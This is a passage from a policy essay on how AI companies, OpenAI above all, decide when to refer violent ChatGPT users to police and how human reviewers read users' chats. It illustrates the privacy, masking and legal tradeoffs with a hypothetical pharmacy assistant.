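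British Columbia has not been a plaintiff in any of these suits. In July its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province had hired lawyers to sue. In September the Government of British Columbia (2026) supported the new complaints but was still exploring its own options. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a post by a lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer, explains that the province wants to recover its costs, including those of a new school. No Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn in such a case. The post presents the investigators' recommendation and the decision to overrule it as facts, but they are still allegations.

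### Target, means and timing

O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. So the earlier rule seems to have relied heavily on those details, though her letter doesn't quote the rule.

A rule that requires a named target, a particular weapon and a date is easy to apply and should produce few false alarms, because idle threats seldom include all three. But it misses anyone who leaves out one detail. Suppose 60% of people planning an attack mention a target to a chatbot, 60% mention a weapon and 30% mention a date. If these are independent, only 11% mention all three. Someone who mentions one detail is probably more likely to mention the others, but the rule could still catch at most 30%, the share who mention a date.

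Flexible criteria let reviewers consider evidence together, such as a grievance against classmates and weeks of questions about guns. They also leave more room for reviewers to disagree, so OpenAI would need to measure agreement and write rulings for borderline cases.

The word "imminent" also needs a clearer definition. The April process still uses it, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, whose owner, Van Rootselaar, attacked eight months later. Perhaps Van Rootselaar's messages suggested an earlier attack. Otherwise, OpenAI must now be interpreting "imminent" quite loosely. A clearer rule would base the decision on how serious the threat looks and use timing only to decide how quickly to call.

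The date of the change matters too. O'Leary dated the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which would put it before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about the exact date. If the new criteria were already in use, the company could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old ones, starting with the most worrying. By its own account, it would probably have referred Van Rootselaar's. The letter doesn't mention any such recheck. A team that loosens a rule for dangerous cases should also recheck old cases under it.

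OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is also hard to evaluate, because the people saying so know what happened. A fairer test would mix the account with 100 others that OpenAI banned for violence in mid-2025, remove the names, and ask experts who haven't seen the conversations to apply the new criteria. The criteria would look very useful if the experts referred her account and five others, but if they referred 60 others as well as hers, OpenAI would have to decide whether it was willing to report that many people.

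### The case for a lower threshold

The rule for reviews, *pdL* > *c*, also works for referrals to the police. Here *p* is the chance that the user will attack somebody, *d* is the chance that the police will prevent it, *L* is the harm of an attack and *c* is the average harm that a referral does. Since *L* is at least one life, a referral can be worthwhile even when *p* is very small.

Suppose OpenAI investigates 1,000 accounts, and five of their owners will attack somebody if nobody intervenes. These figures are invented:

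| Rule | Referrals | Future attackers among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target, means and timing all stated | 20 | 1 |
| Flexible criteria | 200 | 3 |

Under the flexible criteria, the company makes 180 more referrals and reports two more attackers. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the extra referrals prevent one attack on average. The extra referrals are worthwhile if the average one does less than 1/180 of the harm of an attack. Most people would probably accept 180 short, calm police visits to prevent a killing.

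A ban is also a weak response to a violent plan. A banned user may still have a gun, and can open another account or switch to a competitor. The company then loses track of the user. Police can find out things that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a weapon or has threatened someone before. Reviewers who ban someone because they fear a real attack should at least have to write down why they aren't telling the police.

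### False alarms, privacy and the police

People who plan attacks are rare, so lowering the threshold will mostly add alerts about people who would never hurt anyone. Some will be writing crime novels, and others will be angry with an ex-husband or frightened by their own thoughts.

People also tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Privacy is also a reason not to report threats against others, though a weaker one. If users expect a police visit, some who might have been talked out of violence will stop confiding in the chatbot. It is hard to know how many, but OpenAI should still take this harm into account.

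The police response can do serious harm too. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

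This may well have been a good referral, and a threat to a child is about the strongest reason to make one. But it shows how much a referral can harm the person concerned. If the police held each of the 178 harmless people among the extra referrals for 54 days, those people would spend a total of 26 years in custody to prevent one attack. Real police forces wouldn't treat every referral that way, but OpenAI has little control over how they respond, especially in countries where it has no contacts.

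The farmer's lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell whether he had raised a subject himself or was answering a question. OpenAI tells its reviewers to read flagged messages in context, and the police need that context at least as much.

Hindsight makes a missed warning look clearer than it was. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the killings "could have been prevented". A referral would have given the police a chance to prevent them, but officers might have visited, found no crime and left. The public also hears about the one banned user who killed people, but not about users who wrote similar things and never acted on them.

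These objections are good reasons to choose cases carefully, but they don't justify the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025, which the company has abandoned. A lower threshold would do less damage if it came with milder responses. OpenAI could agree with police forces that uncertain cases go to officers trained in assessing threats, and label each referral with how sure it is.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The alert is more promising than the other measures because it informs someone who could help.

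### Who sets the threshold

Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting because he doesn't trust companies to set their own. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly complained to Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. Canada's privacy law doesn't require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police. According to the post on British Columbia's planned lawsuit, the province could pass a reporting law in a single session, while a lawsuit would take years.

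A legal minimum seems better than leaving each company to choose, but if the law penalizes companies for staying silent and not for reporting too much, they will report nearly everything. The police would then have the same problem as the pharmacists with 2,875 flags a day, and a serious threat could go unread in their queue instead of OpenAI's. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a human investigation before each referral and by making companies publish how their referrals turn out.

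Canada's AI Safety Institute may be able to judge how well OpenAI's current rule works. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, reported on April 10 that the institute had access to all of the company's protocols and was working on a report. The report would be most useful if it included the date when the criteria changed and the number of earlier bans that would have led to a referral under the new criteria.

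### More than 200 referrals

In an October 30 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. It added that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

Rijo points out that the post gives no figure for any earlier quarter and no count of the users or conversations behind the referrals. It also doesn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or give the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges. OpenAI would have referred half the accounts it investigated if there were 400 of them, and one in 200 if there were 40,000. Half would suggest a low threshold for referral and one in 200 a high one, unless the software had sent investigators a very different mix of cases.

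Without outcomes, we can't tell from the number of referrals how many were justified. Two hundred referrals could include 100 real plots or none. A rise next quarter could come from more violent users, more users overall, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

OpenAI supports its claim about violent plots with links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about the Brazilian farmer, who left custody on August 13 after 54 days. The authorities must have detained him around June 20, so the referral that led to his arrest was not one of the 200 from July to September. Even if both cases were among the 200, two examples chosen by the company would be weak evidence about the rest.

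OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. Software can match known abuse images against a list, and US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. A threat of violence takes human judgment, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI is neglecting violence. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data. OpenAI now seems to approach the police about violence more often than governments ask it for content, although the periods differ.

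OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data". The report would be most informative if it gave the number of accounts at each step, from flag to referral, and what the police did with each referral. It should also count missed cases, in which reviewers decided not to refer a user who later hurt someone.

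Outcomes would still need careful interpretation, because an arrest doesn't prove that an attack would have happened. If the police visit a man and he never hurts anybody, the visit may have stopped him or he may never have been dangerous. The number of visits where police found a weapon or other signs of preparation would be better evidence than the number of arrests.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI uses a different approach for adults who may harm themselves. In May 2026, it announced that users could nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, for the company to notify in a crisis (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). The contact has to accept within a week, and either person can end the arrangement later.

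If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and no alert goes out without their approval. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The alert tells the contact that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but includes no messages from the chat.

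OpenAI can alert a user's contacts on weaker evidence than it needs for a police referral, because a mistaken alert might cause an awkward phone call, while a mistaken referral could lead to an arrest. The user has also agreed to the alerts in advance, which answers much of the privacy objection. Leaving the messages out of the alert protects the user further, but makes it harder for the contact to judge how quickly to respond.

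The feature can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. Someone who is very isolated may have nobody to nominate, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to send an invitation and wait for a reply. It also wouldn't have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because it covers only self-harm, and a person planning to kill others has good reason not to sign up.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

An alert about suicide is only useful if someone reads it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to deal with millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up". It isn't clear whether the same people review Trusted Contact alerts. OpenAI calls both its team for threats to others and its Trusted Contact team "small", which could mean that few cases reach them or that it has hired too few people.

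The one-hour target is a goal, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how often reviewers meet it. Reviewers need a lot of spare time to meet it. Suppose one reviewer is on duty, reviews take ten minutes on average and alerts arrive at random. With three alerts an hour, about 5% will take longer than an hour in a standard queue model. With five an hour, 37% will, even though the reviewer can handle six. An average wouldn't show how many alerts miss the target, so OpenAI should publish the share it reviews within the hour, including those that arrive at night.

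The pharmacy has a simpler version of the same problem. Its pharmacists start reviewing messages at nine in the morning, ten hours after the customer wrote that she had swallowed the tablets. The chain needs either someone on call overnight for messages like hers or an assistant that tells her to ring for an ambulance herself, without suggesting that anyone at the pharmacy has seen her message.

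## Privacy when people read users' conversations

Reviewers need context to judge a trace, and that context can identify the user even without a name or address. Suppose a woman tells the assistant that she has swallowed sleeping tablets. A pharmacist reviewing the conversation would need her name and address to send an ambulance, but not to judge the assistant's reply. The pharmacist does need to know what she took, when she took it and what other medicines she uses, and a neighbor might recognize her from those details.

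A reviewer may still be able to identify a user after the name is removed from a conversation. Suppose a customer in a town of 20,000 mentions that she teaches chemistry and keeps bees. If one resident in 500 teaches chemistry, one in 200 keeps bees and the two are unrelated, the expected number of residents who do both is 0.2, so she is probably the only one.

### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors sometimes saw whole conversations. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the users' prompts, a few of which contained sensitive personal information.

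The project was about product quality. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) summarizes the rating criteria from Cox's report. Contractors checked whether ChatGPT had answered the prompt and looked for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. They also marked replies in which ChatGPT posed as a person, for example by mentioning its experience as a chef. They flagged factual mistakes only if they were obvious. Separate teams look for threats and self-harm, but OpenAI would still need a way for contractors to pass on a threat they happen to read.

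The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations didn't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before review. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, and Tech Times UK reports that this is more likely in short chats. Reviewers also saw a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this summary appeared above the prompt and sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live.

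Showing contractors the summary is hard to justify for most of these ratings. For example, they don't need to know where a user lives to notice that a response has too many emojis. The summary would help them judge whether ChatGPT had used a remembered fact sensibly, so OpenAI could show it only for that rating.

Other companies also use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin adds that this applies to users who switch the setting on, and that Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Smith (2025) describes interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots and saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other companies.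 Their accounts suggest that some companies removed much less than others, though four people are too few to show how common unredacted data was overall.

### What ChatGPT users had been told

404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

By June 2026, OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* disclosed that authorized staff and outside service providers might access content to improve models, unless the user had opted out. But a user who wanted to know what happened to her chats would more likely have opened OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The March 2026 version of that page explained training and the opt-out but didn't mention human readers, and neither did the June version. Someone who read the page carefully could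 have concluded that only software would process her messages.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. The FAQ probably helps OpenAI's defense, though the plaintiffs can argue that few people would have found it.

Users can opt out in ChatGPT's data controls or through OpenAI's privacy portal. This removes one of the four reasons that OpenAI gives for letting people see users' content:

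| Reason for human access | Does opting out prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Improving models | Yes, for new conversations |
| Investigating abuse or a security incident | No |
| Answering a support request or fixing a fault | No |
| Handling legal matters | No |

Users who have opted out of training may not realize that if they click thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use that entire conversation for training. OpenAI doesn't use temporary chats to improve its models unless the user saves them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Business accounts are opted out of training by default.

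Letting users opt out of review is reasonable, but it makes the reviewed sample less representative. Suppose 20% of the pharmacy chain's customers opt out, mostly people with serious conditions, and the assistant fails them 2% of the time, compared with 1% for everyone else. The true failure rate is 1.2%, but reviewers can measure only the 1%. Weighting can't correct this, since the conversations of customers who opt out have no chance of review. An opt-in setting like Anthropic's gives users more control but probably makes the problem worse, since few people change a default. The chain should state that its reported failure rate covers only customers who allow review.

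### A detail that the reviewer needs

OpenAI strips personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, and in April 2026 it released a version for other companies to use. OpenAI says the model labels every part of a text in one pass and masks eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model can run on a company's own computers, so the pharmacy wouldn't have to send unmasked chats anywhere.

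On a corrected version of a standard benchmark, the filter found 98.08% of the personal information, and 96.79% of what it masked was personal. If the pharmacy's 400 daily reviews contained five personal details each and the filter did equally well on them, it would miss about 38 details a day, leaving at least one in roughly one conversation in 11. Real chats could easily be harder to filter. In another of OpenAI's tests, on text from a specialized field, the filter's F1 score was 54% before OpenAI trained it on examples from that field and 96% afterward.

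OpenAI's privacy filter can miss unusual identifiers, and OpenAI warns that it isn't an anonymization tool. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) points out that a sentence with no obvious identifier can still identify someone when combined with the surrounding text. The filter is meant to catch more of these cases than older tools do, but none of its eight categories obviously covers a combination of job and hobby that could identify someone, such as a chemistry teacher who keeps bees.

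Masking more would protect customers better, but it can also remove the fact that decides the verdict. On September 14, a father writes to the pharmacy's assistant:

> My son was born on August 10 and he's got a fever. Can I give him infant paracetamol?

Masking personal details can remove information that reviewers need to judge an answer. Suppose a user asks how much medicine to give his feverish baby and includes the baby's birth date, and the assistant tells him to give the dose on the packet. If the date shows that the baby is five weeks old, the answer fails for safety, because a fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. If it shows that the baby is five months old, the same answer is ordinary advice. Once a filter masks the date, the two conversations are identical, and even a pharmacist couldn't tell which answer was unsafe.

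The chain can avoid this by replacing the date with the fact the reviewer needs. Software can calculate the baby's age before it masks the birth date, and show "born five weeks ago". It can also replace an address with the name of the nearest branch when the question is about opening hours. This only works for facts that somebody anticipated, so reviewers also need a "can't tell" button that sends the trace to a senior pharmacist with access to the original. Without the button, they will guess, or skip the trace and leave it out of the figures.

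To measure how many failures reviewers miss because of masking, the chain could give half of its pharmacists masked copies of 200 known failures and the rest full copies. If the first group catches 70% and the second 80%, masking makes pharmacists miss about one in eight of the failures they would otherwise find. Each pharmacist should read only one version, because people may notice more on a second reading regardless of masking.

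### Excerpts, access and logs

Showing reviewers only the flagged exchange keeps everything else the customer wrote private, but it also caused one of the disagreements described earlier. A pharmacist failed a harmless answer to "Can I take two?" because he couldn't see which painkiller the customer had named.

The opposite mistake, passing a bad answer because the excerpt hides the problem, is more dangerous. If the customer who asked about ibuprofen had mentioned her blood pressure tablets ten messages earlier, the excerpt would show a normal question and a normal answer, and the pharmacist would have no reason to ask for more. If one failure in ten depends on a message outside the excerpt, pharmacists who catch 80% of failures with the full conversation would catch at most 72% with excerpts. The estimated failure rate would also fall when the chain restricted the view, so the assistant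 would seem to have improved.

A sensible compromise is to open each trace at the flagged exchange and let the reviewer reveal earlier messages with one click. For medical questions, software could also list any medicines and conditions mentioned in the hidden messages at the top of the trace.

**Limiting access** reduces the number of people who could recognize a customer or leak her messages. OpenAI restricts access to "a limited number" of authorized people who need it for their work and have had privacy training. For a product with more than 900 million users, that could mean hundreds of contractors, which is probably more than most users would imagine from the phrase. But a very small team may share blind spots, and if only two pharmacists may open mental health conversations, nobody independent is left to settle their disagreements. The chain could let more people read masked traces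 and reserve the originals for a few.

Logging reviewers' access barely affects the accuracy of their reviews. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to users' content. If someone checks the log, they can find out that a reviewer searched for her ex-husband, but not that she recognized a neighbor in a trace the queue gave her and told a friend. The pharmacy chain should let reviewers hand back any trace from someone they know. It should also not treat every click on earlier messages as suspicious, or pharmacists will stop looking at the context they need.

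### Deletion dates

OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days after the user clears it, unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. A conversation sent to reviewers without a username may therefore remain after the user clears it, and OpenAI might be unable to find that copy because it is no longer linked to the account.

Early deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it also removes evidence. The pharmacy's engineer searched 30 days of conversations for customers who had received the same bad advice about ibuprofen, and found 72 cases. If the chain had deleted everything after a week, she would have found about 17, and nobody would have warned the other 55 or so customers. Early deletion would also prevent reviewers from rechecking old verdicts under a new rubric.

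The chain could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep the verdicts, reasons and rubric version for longer, after checking that the written reasons don't identify anyone. For the test set, an engineer can rewrite a failed conversation with an invented customer, but she should then check that the new version still produces the same failure.

Removing names from the queue creates a problem for those 72 customers too, because a pharmacist can't phone a customer without knowing who they are. The chain can give each trace a code and keep the table that links codes to customers in a separate system. A reviewer who finds dangerous advice sends the code to a colleague who is allowed to look up the customer. This is called pseudonymization, and it protects customers less than anonymization because somebody can still reverse it.

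### Summaries and encryption

A company can learn something about its traffic without anyone reading individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. The system drops groups with too few people, and staff read the remaining descriptions.

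At the pharmacy, a summary might show that 240 customers a month ask about taking painkillers with other medicines. That would be a good reason to review some of those conversations, but it wouldn't reveal that 72 of the answers were wrong. If the chain hid every group with fewer than 50 customers, a dangerous answer that reached 20 people might never appear in a summary. The summarizing model could also fail to identify the blood pressure tablets as important and leave them out, which may be the same mistake the assistant made.

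OpenAI's long-term plans include client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device so that the company can't read them. OpenAI says automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team. For some business customers, OpenAI already keeps content in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it.

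If reviewers saw only the conversations that the software escalated, users would have much more privacy, but the reviewers couldn't measure the software's recall. For someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist, that tradeoff may well be worthwhile. OpenAI could partly make up for the missing data by asking volunteers to share conversations and by testing the software on invented ones, though neither kind would be typical of private use.

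### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at the time why it wants the data, who will receive it or what kinds of recipient will, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. Article 12 requires this information to be easily accessible and in plain language.

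Neither article expressly requires a company to say that people will read the messages, so whether users realize this depends largely on how plainly the company words its notice. OpenAI's privacy policy for EU users lists providing, analyzing and maintaining its services among the purposes for which it uses personal data. Few users would expect from those words alone that a contractor might read their chats. The FAQ's clause on human access is much clearer, but it was harder to find.

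A company may have to tell users about human review even if reviewers can't tell whose messages they are reading. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that an organization needn't disclose that it shares data with a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which it hadn't mentioned in its privacy notice.

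The court held that pseudonymized data isn't always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no reasonable way to identify the commenters, their comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte. But the board could identify them, and the duty to inform depends on the collector's position at the time of collection. The board therefore had to tell them about Deloitte before sending it anything. The case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the concepts it shares with the GDPR in the same way.

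Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI's duty didn't depend on whether a contractor could identify who wrote a prompt. That seems right, but OpenAI may still have complied with the law, because it had published something about human access. A regulator would have to decide whether what it published was accessible and plain enough.

The pharmacy has an additional duty because messages about medicines are health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using this data without a specific ground, such as explicit consent or care provided by professionals bound to secrecy. The chain would need legal advice on which ground covers quality reviews. Telling customers is easier and would take one line above the chat box: "Our pharmacists read some chats to check the assistant's answers."

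The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with human oversight rather than privacy. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a company to read a sample of its chatbot's conversations.

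These duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. A pharmacy assistant that answers questions about deliveries wouldn't normally be covered, but one that decides which patients need emergency care probably would be.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its duties on most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for regulated products. Under the proposal, a separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, would still start on August 2, 2026. A company should check the current text for the dates that apply to its system.

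If the chain did build a triage assistant, masking could make the oversight ineffective, because a pharmacist can't sensibly override a decision about a feverish baby if the software has hidden the baby's age.
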